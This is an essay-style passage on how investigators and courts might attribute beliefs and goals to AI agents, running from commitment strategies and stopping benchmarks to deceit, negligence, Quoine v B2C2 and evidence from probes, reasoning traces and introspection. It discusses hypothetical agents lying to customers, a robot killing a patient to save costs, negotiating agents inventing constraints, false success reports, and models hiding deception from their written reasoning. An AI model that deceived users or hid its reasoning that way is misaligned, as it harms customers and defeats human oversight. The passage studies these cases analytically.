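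In *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (1991), Rao and Georgeff treated how persistently an agent keeps its intentions as a design choice and distinguished three strategies. An agent with blind commitment keeps an intention until it believes it has succeeded. An agent with single-minded commitment also gives up when it no longer believes success is possible. An agent with open-minded commitment keeps the intention until it believes it has succeeded or no longer has the underlying goal.

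| What happens | Blind | Single-minded | Open-minded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The agent learns that the laptop has arrived | Gives up | Gives up | Gives up |
| The agent learns that no shop will ever sell one for under €900 | Continues | Gives up | Gives up |
| The user cancels, and the agent drops the underlying goal | Continues | Continues | Gives up |

The program that scheduled landings at Sydney airport was single-minded, since it also dropped a sequence that it believed had become impossible.

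Knowing the strategy helps an investigator interpret an agent's persistence. If an agent kept looking for a laptop after the user cancelled the request, it might have read the cancellation and continued because it is single-minded, or it might be open-minded and never have received the message. The investigator can check the log for the message, then give the same message to a copy of the agent.

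### Goals that are never finished

Some goals, called maintenance goals, are never finally achieved. For example, an office agent may have to keep at least 20 toner cartridges in stock. It stops ordering when the stock reaches 20, but if someone then takes three cartridges, it orders three more. Buying one laptop, by contrast, is an achievement goal.

Sartor's second condition doesn't fit maintenance goals well. The stored number 20 doesn't change when a delivery arrives, just as a thermostat's dial doesn't move when the room is warm. We could accurately say that each shortage creates a temporary goal of buying the missing cartridges, which ends when they are delivered, but this leaves out the stored number that links all these orders.

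A better test comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's definition of a homeostatic system, which Sartor quotes in a note about functions. In such a system, if something pushes a certain variable outside its range, other parts of the system change to bring it back. Nozick didn't require the system to cope with disturbances of every size. A heating system can have the function of keeping a house warm even if it couldn't do so with the roof off.

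The investigator can undo a success by removing three cartridges from the shelf and updating the stock record. An agent with the maintenance goal will order replacements, while an agent that only had the achievement goal of bringing the stock up to 20 once will do nothing. She can also change the stored number from 20 to 30 and see whether the stock settles at 30, which would show that the stored number guides the orders.

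Sartor's test is harder to apply to an agent that tries to earn as much money as possible. No amount of money would make it stop, so no particular sum passes the test as its goal. Yet it may pursue money more persistently than the purchasing agent pursues laptops. The investigator has to find out which quantity the agent increases when it can't increase them all. If it repeatedly accepts lower sales in return for higher profit, profit is the better candidate for its goal.

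An agent that maximises its chance of success may never stop pursuing a goal, even one with a clear finishing point. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the example of a machine that has to make exactly one million paperclips. Since it can never be completely certain that it has made them, it may go on checking forever.

Suppose an agent has ordered a laptop, and the order has a 98% chance of arriving. A second, independent order would raise the chance that at least one arrives to 1 − 0.02² = 99.96%. An agent that cares only about this probability will place the second order, and then a third. If it also counts costs and values having a laptop at €1,000, the second order is worth only 0.0196 × €1,000 = €19.60 to it, so it won't pay the €879 price. It then looks as if the agent has given up an achieved goal, but it would order again if the price fell to €10. The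 investigator can test this by offering it that price.

Finally, something outside the agent may end its activity. If the user said "buy a laptop by Friday", the agent can recognise on Saturday that it has failed and drop the goal. If the operator's software shuts the agent down every Friday night, the activity stops at about the same time, but without the agent giving up the goal. Running a copy without the shutdown would distinguish the two cases. In the maze experiments by Arghal and colleagues, letting each run continue for a few steps after the model reached the goal square would have given some evidence of whether it gave up the goal.

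### What has to change in a language model

After a language model buys a laptop as instructed, its weights are unchanged and the instruction is usually still in its context. The activations at the instruction's tokens usually stay the same too, because the shop's confirmation comes later. If the model has given up the goal, the change has to be in how later activations use the instruction.

Suppose that at the current token one activation, *g*, is 1 if the text contains an instruction to buy a laptop, and another, *d*, is 1 if the text contains a confirmation of the purchase. A unit that makes the model place an order receives *g* − *d* as input. Before the confirmation, the input is 1 − 0 = 1, so the model orders. Afterwards, it is 1 − 1 = 0, so the model doesn't order, even though *g* is still 1.

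A probe that reads *g* would therefore find the instruction as easily after the purchase as before it. This wouldn't show that the model still has the goal, since the model also needs the instruction to answer questions such as "What did I ask you to buy?" The better candidate for the goal is the unit's output, which leads to the order and disappears after success. Sartor's wording similarly allows a state to persist if it changes so that it stops producing the behaviour. In a real network, an investigator should look for a state that distinguishes unfinished tasks from completed ones, then test whether changing it makes the model resume or stop work.

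A model with this arrangement could also return to a completed task. If the surrounding software shortens the text and leaves out the confirmation, *d* falls to 0 and the model orders a second laptop. Like the agent whose confirmation went missing, it has lost the information that it had succeeded.

### Letting software decide when to stop

Developers can also put the decision to stop in the program around the model, as in the coding agent from *openJiuwen*. Its evaluator assigns one of three labels: "complete" if it judges the goal achieved, "blocked" if it finds no way to proceed, and "continue" to allow another attempt. The first two correspond roughly to Cohen and Levesque's conditions. The program checks limits on attempts, time and resources separately, so if it logs both results, an investigator can distinguish a task judged complete from one that ran out of time.

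The investigator also needs to know where the label came from. In *openJiuwen*, the program can use the working model's own report, a separate evaluation, or both. Suppose the model reports that it has finished, but a separate evaluator returns "continue" and the program starts another attempt. The model may have given up the goal while the larger system still has it, so the investigator would have to say whether she was attributing the goal to the model or to the larger system.

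The published tests of *openJiuwen* measure how many tasks the whole system completes, not how often its labels are correct. A "complete" label is therefore evidence only of what the system took to be true.

### Models that finish a task and carry on

Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Done, But Not Sure*, tested how well models stop without this kind of help. Their test, VIGIL, has 1,000 episodes set in simulated houses, and they ran it on 20 models that can process images. One task, for example, is to find a lamp and turn it on. At each step, the model receives the instruction, one picture from the agent's point of view, and up to 20 turns of its earlier dialogue. It gets no feedback on whether its actions succeeded. It has to end the episode with a report, such as "success", which the test compares with the state of the house.

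The researchers measured how often each model ended an episode with the house in the required state, and how often it also ended with a correct report. ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.8 reached the required state in 40.4% of episodes and did both in 37.1%. For InternVL3.5-38B, an open-weight model, the figures were 39.9% and 17.4%. The two models were about equally good at reaching the required state, but InternVL was much worse at ending with a correct report.

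In 201 of the 399 episodes where InternVL reached the required state, it ran out of steps without sending a report. Most of its actions after reaching that state were attempts to move around the house.

The totals include 125 episodes in which the model only had to report whether something was on or off, or open or closed. It had nothing to achieve in these episodes, so they provide little evidence about whether it gives up a goal. We can exclude them by using the published percentages for each kind of task.

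| Model | Other episodes ending in the required state | Closed correctly | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 286 | 271 | 95% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 291 | 105 | 36% |

Without those episodes, the difference between the models is even clearer. Slow reporting doesn't seem to explain it, because in the ten models the researchers analysed in detail, correct reports came on average only 0.9 to 1.9 steps after the model first reached the required state.

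Chen and colleagues also checked whether obstacles were using up the models' steps. They repeated the test and gave the models two extra signals, one when an object was too far away to use and one when something blocked the model's path. InternVL's blocked moves fell from 11.94 to 7.38 per episode, but its share of correctly closed episodes rose by only 1.5 percentage points, compared with 12.6 points for Doubao. Obstacles are therefore unlikely to be the main reason InternVL failed to close its episodes.

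### What the wandering could mean

It would be easy to conclude that Doubao gives up its goals after success and InternVL doesn't. But Chen and colleagues say that a failure in their test doesn't identify a unique internal cause. If InternVL turns on a lamp and then wanders off, there are several possible explanations:

- it didn't notice that the lamp was on, so it kept the goal for the same reason as the agent whose confirmation went missing;
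- it noticed that the lamp was on but didn't work out that this completed the task;
- it recognised that the task was complete, but the state that had driven its search continued to do so;
- it gave up the goal but failed to send the report, which is a separate action;
- it never had the goal, and turned on the lamp by habit or luck.

Only the third explanation clearly describes a state that fails Sartor's condition. In the first two, the model keeps its goal because it lacks the belief that would make it give the goal up.

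A correct report is also ambiguous, because a model that sends reports very readily will sometimes send one just after succeeding. Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, had a gap of only 4.1 points between its two scores, but it sent false reports in 69.9% of episodes. Doubao sent false reports in 37.2% of episodes, so the 95% in the table may overstate how well it recognises success.

In the ten models analysed in detail, 65% to 88% of false reports of success came when the model had made no measurable progress. Chen and colleagues say that such a model might have misjudged the situation or might just be using the report to end the episode.

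### An experiment that could identify the cause

Researchers could investigate InternVL further because its weights are public. They would first need to distinguish a state that represents "the lamp is on" from one that represents "the task is complete". They could show the model the same pictures with two instructions, one to turn the lamp on and the other to turn it off. A lit lamp would then mean that the task is complete under the first instruction and incomplete under the second.

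Whether the task is complete depends on the lamp's state and the instruction together. A linear probe can't combine these itself, just as it couldn't work out a disc's colour in Othello. So if the probe can read "complete" from the activations in new examples, the model has probably combined them.

The researchers could then apply both probes to the steps after InternVL turns on a lamp and fails to report success. If neither probe detects its property, the model may not have noticed the lamp. If only the "lamp is on" probe detects its property, the model probably didn't connect the lamp with its task. To test whether the "complete" state affects what the model reports, they could add that state during an unfinished episode, see whether the model reports success, and compare the result with adding an unrelated state of the same size.

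If both probes detect their properties, the researchers still have to find out whether the model has given up the goal. They could look for the state that steers the model towards the lamp by comparing runs where the instruction names the lamp with runs where it names the television. Copying this state from a television run into a lamp run should send the model to the television. If no state has this effect and changing the instruction doesn't change where the model goes, the model probably never had the goal.

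Once they have found such a state, they can make the same change just after the model has turned on the lamp. If the model heads for the television, the state is still directing its behaviour, and the model hasn't given up the goal. If it wanders about as before, even though the same change reliably redirects it in unfinished episodes, the state has probably lost its effect, as Sartor's condition requires, and the model's failure is that it doesn't send the report.

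## Matching the finding to what the law asks

A finding that an AI system had a certain belief or goal matters in court only if a legal rule makes it relevant. Some rules depend on a belief, some on a goal, and many on neither. The beliefs and goals that do matter are usually those of people or companies, so even a well-supported finding about an AI system may not bear on what the court has to decide.

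Suppose the shop's sales agent, a language model with access to the product database, tells a customer that an electric heater switches itself off if it falls over. The heater has no such switch. The customer puts it in her son's bedroom, where it falls over and starts a fire that injures him. She could sue the shop for deceit or negligence, and a prosecutor might consider whether anyone has committed a crime.

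### Assent and mistake

Contract law mostly goes by what a party's words and conduct reasonably convey, so the shop has sold the customer a heater whatever its managers or its agent had in mind. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) illustrates this with *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a 1954 Virginia case. Zehmer signed an agreement to sell his farm and later claimed he had been joking. The court enforced the sale because the buyer could reasonably believe he was serious.

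In Sartor's view, the agent's contracts bind the shop because the shop decided to let the agent make them, and customers can recognise that decision. The managers needn't have wanted or been able to predict a particular sale. He makes an exception when someone asks an agent to forward words that happen to read like an offer and the recipient knows this. In that case, there is no contract.

Mistake does depend on a belief. Sartor imagines an agent that offers a gold ring for €20 because an expert wrongly listed it in the database as gold-coated silver, although the website's photograph shows the words "solid gold 18 K". A court that looked only at the messages would have to enforce the sale, since the offer and the acceptance match. Sartor would let the seller cancel it, as with the €1,000 laptop offered for €10, because the buyer could have noticed the mistake.

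He would also ask who set each term. The court should ask whether the shop's owner was mistaken if the owner set the price, and whether the agent was mistaken if the agent worked it out. An investigator therefore needs to find out who set a term before she looks for a mistake behind it.

### Ether at 250 times the market price

In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal had to decide whose knowledge counts when two programs trade with each other. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and traded on it with its own software. B2C2, a trading firm, also used software to trade there. In April 2017 Quoine failed to make some necessary changes to its systems, and its trading program stopped producing new offers, leaving few on the exchange.

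Two other customers had borrowed to trade. The exchange's software calculated that their collateral no longer covered their loans, and automatically used their bitcoin to buy ether, another cryptocurrency, at the best price available. That price came from B2C2's program. Its programmer, Maxime Boonen, had set fallback prices for when there were too few offers to calculate a market price, and his fallback for selling was 10 bitcoin per ether. The going rate was about 0.04. B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for about 309 ether, which were worth roughly 12 bitcoin.

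Nobody on either side knew about the trades as they happened. Quoine discovered them the next day and reversed them, although its terms made completed trades irreversible. B2C2 sued. Quoine argued that the trades were based on a mistake, since the two customers would never have knowingly agreed to such a price. Under Singapore law, a mistake of this kind makes a contract void if the other party actually knew of it. If that party didn't know but should have, and also behaved unconscionably, a court may set the contract aside.

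Four of the five judges rejected this defence. The programs were deterministic (the same input always produced the same output), so the majority examined what the programmer, Boonen, knew between writing the program and the trades. They asked whether he had known, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would accept his fallback price, and whether he had set out to exploit that. They concluded that he hadn't. They also thought that any mistake the two customers made was about how the exchange would operate, not about a term of the contract. B2C2 therefore won on the contract, although the court rejected its separate claim that Quoine had held its bitcoin on trust.

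Jonathan Mance dissented. He thought it made little sense to look for knowledge of a mistake in the mind of someone who had written the program before anything went wrong. He asked instead what a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have thought of the trades. Such a trader would have realised at once that a serious malfunction had occurred, so Mance would have set the trades aside.

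Neither approach required the judges to consider what B2C2's program believed. On Sartor's test, the program probably did believe that there were too few offers to calculate a price, since some state in it matched that situation and triggered the fallback. But nothing in the judges' account suggests that it represented anyone as mistaken. Inspecting the program would therefore have supported the majority's result on actual knowledge, but would have left open what B2C2 should have known.

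The majority's approach works less well for a language model that negotiates prices. Boonen chose the figure of 10 himself, so it made sense to ask why. Nobody chooses the individual prices that a trained network will offer, and its developers' knowledge during training may have little to do with a particular sale. This is true even if the network is deterministic, so determinism matters less than whether a person chose the rule that produced the price.

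### Lies and accidents

To win a claim for deceit, the customer would have to show what the speaker did or didn't believe and what the speaker's goal was. In *Derry v Peek* (1889), the House of Lords held that a false statement is fraudulent if the speaker knows that it is false, doesn't believe it or doesn't care whether it is true. The speaker must also intend the other person to rely on the statement.

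If the agent selling the heater believed that the switch existed, it made an honest mistake. But if it had no belief about the switch either way, it said something it didn't believe, and a human salesman who did that would be committing fraud. Finding no belief could therefore help the customer, provided the investigator has done enough to rule out a belief that her probes missed.

The customer can't sue the agent itself, so she has to connect its statement to the shop. Gervais and Nay point to the rule in American agency law that makes a business liable for misrepresentations by agents who appear to have its authority. They argue that the same reasoning should apply to AI agents.

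When the machine is the victim instead, the Fraud Act doesn't require it to have a false belief.

Negligence requires a failure to take reasonable care, but not a belief or a goal. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), an airline's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. A tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to compensate him because it hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The tribunal didn't have to decide what the chatbot believed. It also rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

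Sartor gives an example in which an agent's belief and goal would affect liability in tort. A purchasing agent sends another company's computer the message "price offered Euro 75", and because of a rare fault, the message crashes that computer. If the agent was only making an offer, Sartor would not hold its user liable for such an unlikely result. He would if the agent knew about the fault and sent the message to cause the crash, because otherwise people could deploy agents that exploit faults in other systems without having to pay for the damage.

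Both agents send the same message, so this is a good argument for looking at more than the act itself. Strict liability, which requires no fault, would also make the malicious agent's user pay, but it would make the innocent agent's user pay too.

### Purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence

The *Model Penal Code*'s four levels of fault require different evidence about the same fire. A person who starts it causes an injury purposely if causing the injury is his conscious object, and knowingly if he is aware that the injury is practically certain to follow. He causes it recklessly if he consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk of it, and negligently if he should have been aware of such a risk. Recklessness and negligence also require that his conduct depart grossly from what the law expects.

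| Legal question | Belief needed | Goal needed | Whose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contractual assent | None | None, apart from a decision to contract through software | The party using the software |
| Mistake | A false belief, and usually the other side's knowledge of it or reason to know | None | Both parties; for B2C2, its programmer |
| Deceiving a machine, under the Fraud Act | That the statement is, or might be, untrue or misleading | Making a gain or causing a loss | The person making the statement |
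| Deceit in tort | That the statement is false, or no belief that it is true | Getting someone to rely on it | The speaker, or a company answering for the speaker |
| Negligence in tort | None | None | Nobody's |
| Purpose | About any relevant circumstances | Causing the result | The defendant |
| Knowledge | That the result is practically certain | None | The defendant |
| Recklessness | That there is a serious risk | None | The defendant |
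| Criminal negligence | None | None | Nobody's |

Suppose the agent knew that the switch was missing and said otherwise to sell the heater. It didn't have the goal of starting a fire, so even if the law treated it like a human defendant, a prosecutor could not show that it acted with the purpose of injuring the boy. She might show recklessness if the agent's internal states also represented the risk of fire.

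The words "conscious" and "consciously" are a further obstacle, since beliefs and goals in Sartor's sense don't require consciousness. *AI Systems Under Criminal Law* (Lagioia and Sartor, 2019) replaces conscious awareness with the abilities to take in information about a situation, combine it into an overall picture, and predict what will happen next. The sales agent would have to read in the database that the heater lacks the switch, connect this with the customer's plan to put the heater in a child's bedroom, and predict the danger. An investigator could test for each ability, but a court that read "conscious" literally would still not accept these abilities as awareness.

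The Code also treats a person as knowing a fact if he is aware of a high probability that it exists, unless he actually believes that it doesn't. Gervais and Nay connect this with wilful blindness, the rule that people can't escape liability by deliberately avoiding knowledge. They argue that a court could infer this awareness when a company uses an AI system for a dangerous purpose and refuses to test how it behaves.

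### Side effects

In *Definitions of Intent Suitable for Algorithms* (2021), Hal Ashton proposed definitions of intent that could apply to learning algorithms as well as humans. An agent has oblique intent towards a side effect if it directly intends something else and foresees the side effect as virtually certain. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, foreseeing that the fire is virtually certain to destroy Alice's car. He obliquely intends to destroy the car, although that is not his goal.

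To establish oblique intent, an investigator therefore has to find a belief about something the agent is indifferent to. Sartor's test makes this difficult, because it requires a belief to enable the system to react suitably, and Bob's prediction about the car didn't change anything he did. The investigator can create a situation in which the prediction matters, for example by telling a copy of the agent to avoid damaging vehicles. Suppose the copy then chose another plan, but returned to the first when she edited its prediction about the car. This would show that the prediction could guide its behaviour, even though it hadn't affected the original decision.

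How certain a side effect is also depends on how it is described. Suppose each heater has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a fire. An agent that sells one heater has no reason to expect a fire. If copies of the agent sell 10,000 heaters, the chance of at least one fire is about 99.995% (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰), assuming the fires are independent.

Nobody would conclude from this that the agent knew this particular boy would be hurt. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, suggests applying the certainty test only to harm suffered by a particular victim or by someone in a small, localised group. Otherwise, any large manufacturer would count as intending the accidents its products are statistically bound to cause.

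### The case for distinguishing lies from errors

Lagioia and Sartor's most practical reason for examining a system's mental states is that different failures need different remedies. They compare two medical robots that each kill a patient with a drug the patient is allergic to. The first doesn't know about the allergy. The second does, and chooses the drug in order to kill the patient and avoid the cost of an expensive treatment. The first robot needs better information or a narrower job, but better information wouldn't make the second one safe. Its developers need to stop it from adopting such plans.

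Likewise, if the agent believed that the heater had the switch, the shop might only have to correct the database. If it lied to make the sale, the shop would have to change how the agent pursues sales, or stop it from making safety claims at all. To prevent another fire, the shop needs to know which of these happened, whatever it owes the customer.

Lagioia and Sartor applied their account to the Random Darknet Shopper, an art project from 2014. Each week a program spent up to $100 in bitcoin on a random item from a dark web market. Its purchases included fake designer jeans, cigarettes and ten ecstasy pills. Swiss prosecutors seized the program and the pills, but dropped the case three months later because they decided that the public interest in the artwork justified possessing and exhibiting the drugs.

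On Sartor's test, the program may have had the goal of buying the item it picked. But picking at random doesn't require a state that represents the item as an illegal drug, so the program could have had that goal without the belief that would make the purchase a knowing one. The artists, however, presumably knew that a random purchase on such a market might be illegal.

If they had set up the program specifically to buy drugs, the law could have treated it as an "innocent agent", like a child whom an adult sends to steal. The adult is then the perpetrator, and only the adult's mental state matters.

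Lagioia and Sartor accept that an AI system could in principle be criminally responsible if it could understand its situation and take norms and sanctions into account. They wouldn't require moral feelings, since the law generally holds psychopaths responsible without them. Even then, they think legislators should decide whether to punish AI systems by considering whether punishment would deter crime.

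One of their suggestions for proving intent would blur the distinction between goals and beliefs. They discuss a legal presumption that people intend highly likely results they could have anticipated, and apply it to AI systems that predict the effects of their actions. This is reasonable where knowledge is enough for guilt. But where the law requires purpose, the presumption would treat every foreseen side effect as one of the system's goals.

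### The case for ignoring the machine's mind

Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin take the opposite approach in *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024). They argue that AI programs lack intentions but still create risks for people. The law can either ascribe intentions to such entities or judge conduct by an objective standard, usually reasonableness. Ayres and Balkin favour objective standards and would hold responsible the people and companies that design and use the programs. In their view, a company shouldn't be able to reduce its duty of care by replacing an employee with software.

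In the heater case, a court following their approach would ask whether a reasonable shop would have let its agent make safety claims without checking them against the database. The customer wouldn't have to prove whether the agent lied or made an error, so she could win without access to its activations. This is a major advantage, since few customers could obtain or interpret that evidence.

A Florida court reasoned similarly in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a lawsuit over the suicide of a fourteen-year-old who had become attached to a chatbot. Gervais and Nay explain that when the court allowed claims to proceed, it focused on the product's design and on whether the company could have foreseen that users would become dependent on it. The plaintiff didn't have to show that the chatbot intended harm.

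Objective standards can be justified without Ayres and Balkin's premise that AI programs have no intentions. A shop should check safety claims whether or not its agent can lie. But objective standards don't cover cases where the shop took every reasonable precaution and its agent still deceived a customer. Legislators then have to choose between leaving the loss with the customer and imposing strict liability, unless the law takes account of what the agent was doing.

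Evidence about the agent's internal states can also matter under an objective standard. Suppose the shop's engineers had found a month earlier that the agent represented some of its safety claims as false while making them, but the shop had kept using it. That finding would be powerful evidence against the shop because it would show what the shop knew.

### Intent as a legal tool

Gervais and Nay agree that responsibility should stay with people and companies, but they would let courts treat an AI system's conduct as intentional. They see legal intent as a tool for deciding who should bear which consequences, and think it has never simply described someone's mental state. Courts infer intent from conduct, and they attribute knowledge to corporations by combining what different employees know. So a court could treat a system's conduct as intentional for a particular purpose without first establishing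 that the system really has intentions.

Courts infer intent from conduct, but that doesn't show that intent is only a legal tool. Doctors infer infections from symptoms, but an infection isn't a set of symptoms. Corporate knowledge better supports Gervais and Nay's view, since a court can combine the knowledge of two employees who have never spoken. Even then, the court starts from what real people knew.

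They propose that courts consider five factors: how independently the system acts, how persistently it pursues a goal, whether its design leads people to rely on it, how hard its behaviour is to explain, and where the company uses it. In the heater case, most of these would favour treating the false claim as intentional in tort, because the agent made it without being told to, the shop presented the agent as an adviser, and the conversation concerned a child's bedroom.

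But the last three factors would count equally against an agent that had repeated an error in the database. Though they are good reasons to make the shop pay, they don't help a court distinguish a lie from an honest mistake.

Gervais and Nay support their factors with an experiment on persistence. They told an AI agent to build a web server with a login system, and disrupted its work with missing software, file permission errors, network conflicts and corrupted settings. Over 50 trials the agent changed its methods, sometimes switching to another programming language, and hardly ever just repeated a failed command. It never switched to a different goal, even in trials where it gave up. It also succeeded more often with all four kinds of disruption than with mild disruption. They suggest that severe disruption forced it to abandon failing methods entirely.

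William James took this kind of behaviour as a sign of purpose, but seeing no switches of goal in 50 trials doesn't show that the true rate is zero. If it were 6%, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none. Gervais and Nay also report that Claude Code, an AI programming tool, built and ran the experiments and made the first evaluation with little human direction. They present this as further evidence of autonomy, but it also makes the result depend on how reliably Claude Code detected a change of goal.

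In a second experiment, two AI agents negotiated a software licence in 100 sessions. They invented budget limits and cost constraints that weren't in their instructions. We would need evidence about the agents' beliefs to tell whether these were lies in the full sense or just things a negotiator would typically say.

Gervais and Nay's narrower conclusion doesn't depend on the answer. A company that knows about such behaviour can't easily claim that its agent's false statement was unforeseeable, so the experiments help show whether the company itself was reckless. This is more useful for the shop than the finding about web servers.

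### Using the system as evidence against its makers

*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) also uses features of an AI system to judge the people behind it. The framework treats the system's goal-directedness as evidence of human intent, its ability to predict outcomes as evidence of what people could foresee, and its safety features as evidence of how much care they took. The paper calls this a "permeable" legal fiction because courts would look through the AI system to its developers and users, whereas a corporation can shield its shareholders.

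In the heater case, a court might first look at how the developers trained the sales agent. Rewarding it for hiding safety defects would be strong evidence that they intended customers to be misled, while rewarding it only for sales would be evidence of recklessness or negligence at most. The court would then check whether the agent's logs contained warnings, such as a high risk score for unsupported safety claims.

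Finally, the court would ask whether better safeguards were worth their cost. Mukherjee and Chang use Judge Learned Hand's formula, under which failing to take a precaution is negligent if the precaution's burden *B* is less than the probability of harm *P* multiplied by the loss *L*. Suppose checking every safety claim against the database would cost €20,000 a year and prevent a 2% annual chance of a fire causing €2 million in damage. Then *P* × *L* is €40,000, so the shop should have paid for the checks.

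Rewarding an agent for sales doesn't establish that the agent had the goal of selling. In CoinRun, a network rewarded for reaching a coin ran past it. But Mukherjee and Chang are trying to prove human fault, and a reward is much better evidence of what the designers wanted than of what the network learned to pursue.

Their treatment of foreseeability is less convincing. They suggest that developers should answer for risks reflected in the training data, although they acknowledge that courts have yet to decide how far this responsibility extends. Training data drawn from much of the internet covers almost every known hazard, so this standard could make nearly any accident foreseeable. A logged warning is better evidence, because someone at the shop could have read it before the fire.

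### Having a belief without being a legal person

None of these findings would make the sales agent a defendant. A legal person is something that can have legal rights or duties, and having a belief in Sartor's sense doesn't give a system either. Mukherjee and Chang note that Idaho and Utah have passed laws denying personhood to AI. Those laws don't prevent a court from hearing evidence about what an AI system represented.

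Sartor distinguishes having rights and duties of one's own from being able to create them for someone else. When the sales agent sells a heater, it creates a duty for the shop to deliver it, but acquires no duty itself. He considered giving software agents their own funds, from which creditors could recover money. But he noted that an agent has no fixed address and can disappear or multiply into identical copies, and that its owner could empty the fund before anyone sued. He thought it would be safer for a company to use the agents and be responsible for their contracts.

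Gervais and Nay add that the law can attribute intent for one rule at a time, while personhood brings a set of consequences. A finding that supports a tort claim against the shop doesn't show that the agent can own property or commit a crime. They compare this with the law on dangerous animals, under which a keeper may have to pay for harm an animal causes without a court deciding what the animal intended.

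### Statutes that avoid the question

Many legislatures have dealt with responsibility for software without referring to its mental states. In the United States, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act and the federal E-SIGN Act recognise contracts made by "electronic agents", even if no person reviews them at the time.

UNCITRAL, the United Nations trade law commission, adopted the *Model Law on Automated Contracting* in 2024 as a template for national laws. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, it attributes an automated system's actions to the person who uses the system for that purpose, even if the outcome was unexpected. But the other party can't rely on an action if the system's user couldn't reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it. This exception still depends on people's knowledge and expectations. A court applying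 it to a case like *Quoine* would probably ask a question closer to Mance's than to the majority's.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive covers software and makes manufacturers liable for certain harm from defective products without proof of fault. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Under such a rule, the boy's family could claim for his injury without proving what anyone believed, but they would have to show that the heater or the software was defective and that the defect caused the fire.

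California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still offer evidence about causation and about what they could foresee.

The shop therefore couldn't defeat a claim in California by proving that the agent had invented the switch on its own. It could still try to show from the agent's logs and activations that nobody could have foreseen this. The customer could use the same records to show that the agent had received the correct entry before it answered her, and that a simple check would have caught the false statement.

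## Judging how strong the evidence from inside a system is

Suppose the customer in the heater case sues for deceit and calls an expert, who testifies that the shop's sales agent knew the heater had no safety switch. The judge can't examine the agent's activations herself, so she has to decide how far to trust the expert's claim. That depends on what kind of evidence the expert used and how often that kind of evidence is wrong.

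| Evidence | What the expert might report | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stored data | The text the agent received included the database entry "no switch" | Whether the agent used the entry |
| Replayed activations | A probe classified the agent's claim as one it represented as false | Whether the probe is right, and whether the state affected the answer |
| Intervention | Changing that state in a copy changed the copy's answer | Whether the change also altered something else |
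| Written reasoning | Before answering, the agent wrote that the heater had no switch | Whether that line led to the answer |
| The agent's own account | Asked afterwards, the agent wrote that it had known | Whether the account reflects the earlier state at all |

### Records and replays

Stored data is the easiest kind of evidence to check, and it is often most useful as evidence that a system didn't know something. If the database entry never reached the agent, it could hardly have known about this particular heater.

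Developers rarely save a model's activations, because there are so many of them. For example, each of the 80 layers in Llama 3.3 70B outputs 8,192 activations per token, so a conversation of 2,000 tokens produces about 1.3 billion numbers. But the expert can usually recompute them by running the same weights on the same text. She has to include the agent's original replies in that text, because the model might write different ones if it had to answer again.

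An expert can replay the logged conversation to return the model to the state that produced its answer, which is impossible with a human witness's brain. This works only if the replay matches the original exactly. If the provider has updated the model since the sale, or the log leaves out the shop's instructions to the agent, the expert is examining a different state. When the replay does match, the best evidence that the state affected the answer is that changing the state changes the answer, provided that an unrelated change of the same size doesn't have the same effect.

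### Written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning can influence the answer, as it did with the probability judgements in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, but so can factors that don't appear in it.

Anthropic researchers measured how often models' written reasoning mentions a hint that changed their answer in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is A, and looked at the cases where the hint made the model switch to the hinted answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Both models date from early 2025, so newer models may have different rates.

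So if the sales agent never mentions the missing switch in its reasoning, that is weak evidence that it had no belief about the switch. A line such as "no switch, but she'll only buy it if it has one" would be much stronger evidence of a lie. The expert can test the line's influence by deleting it, letting a copy of the agent continue from there several times, and seeing whether the false claim becomes less common. She should also find out how the developers trained the model. If they penalised reasoning that mentioned deceiving customers, the model may have learned to deceive customers without mentioning it.

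### The system's own account

A system's answer to "Did you know?" is usually the weakest evidence in the table, because a model can write a plausible account of its own states without access to them. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested whether such accounts from Anthropic's Claude models depend on the models' internal states at all.

In one experiment, Lindsey showed a model a sentence and asked it to reply with the word that came to mind. Lindsey then replaced the reply with a random word, such as "bread", and asked the model whether it had meant to say that or if it was an accident. The model typically said it was an accident.

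Lindsey then repeated the test, but added a pattern of activations that represents "bread" while the model was processing the original sentence, before the forced reply. Claude Opus 4.1 was now less likely to call the word an accident. In some cases it claimed the word was intentional and made up a reason why bread had come to mind. The effect was smaller when he added the pattern for an unrelated word, and absent when he added the "bread" pattern after the reply.

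The model's answer about its intention depended on its earlier activations, not only on rereading the conversation. But it was wrong when it accepted the word as its own, because Lindsey had chosen the word. An expert who relied on that answer would have blamed the model for something it hadn't chosen to say.

In another experiment, Opus 4.1 noticed and correctly named an artificially added concept only about 20% of the time, even with the best settings. When Lindsey asked it just whether it was experiencing anything unusual, adding a concept raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of the 50 answers suggested that it recognised the concept. He calls the ability "highly unreliable".

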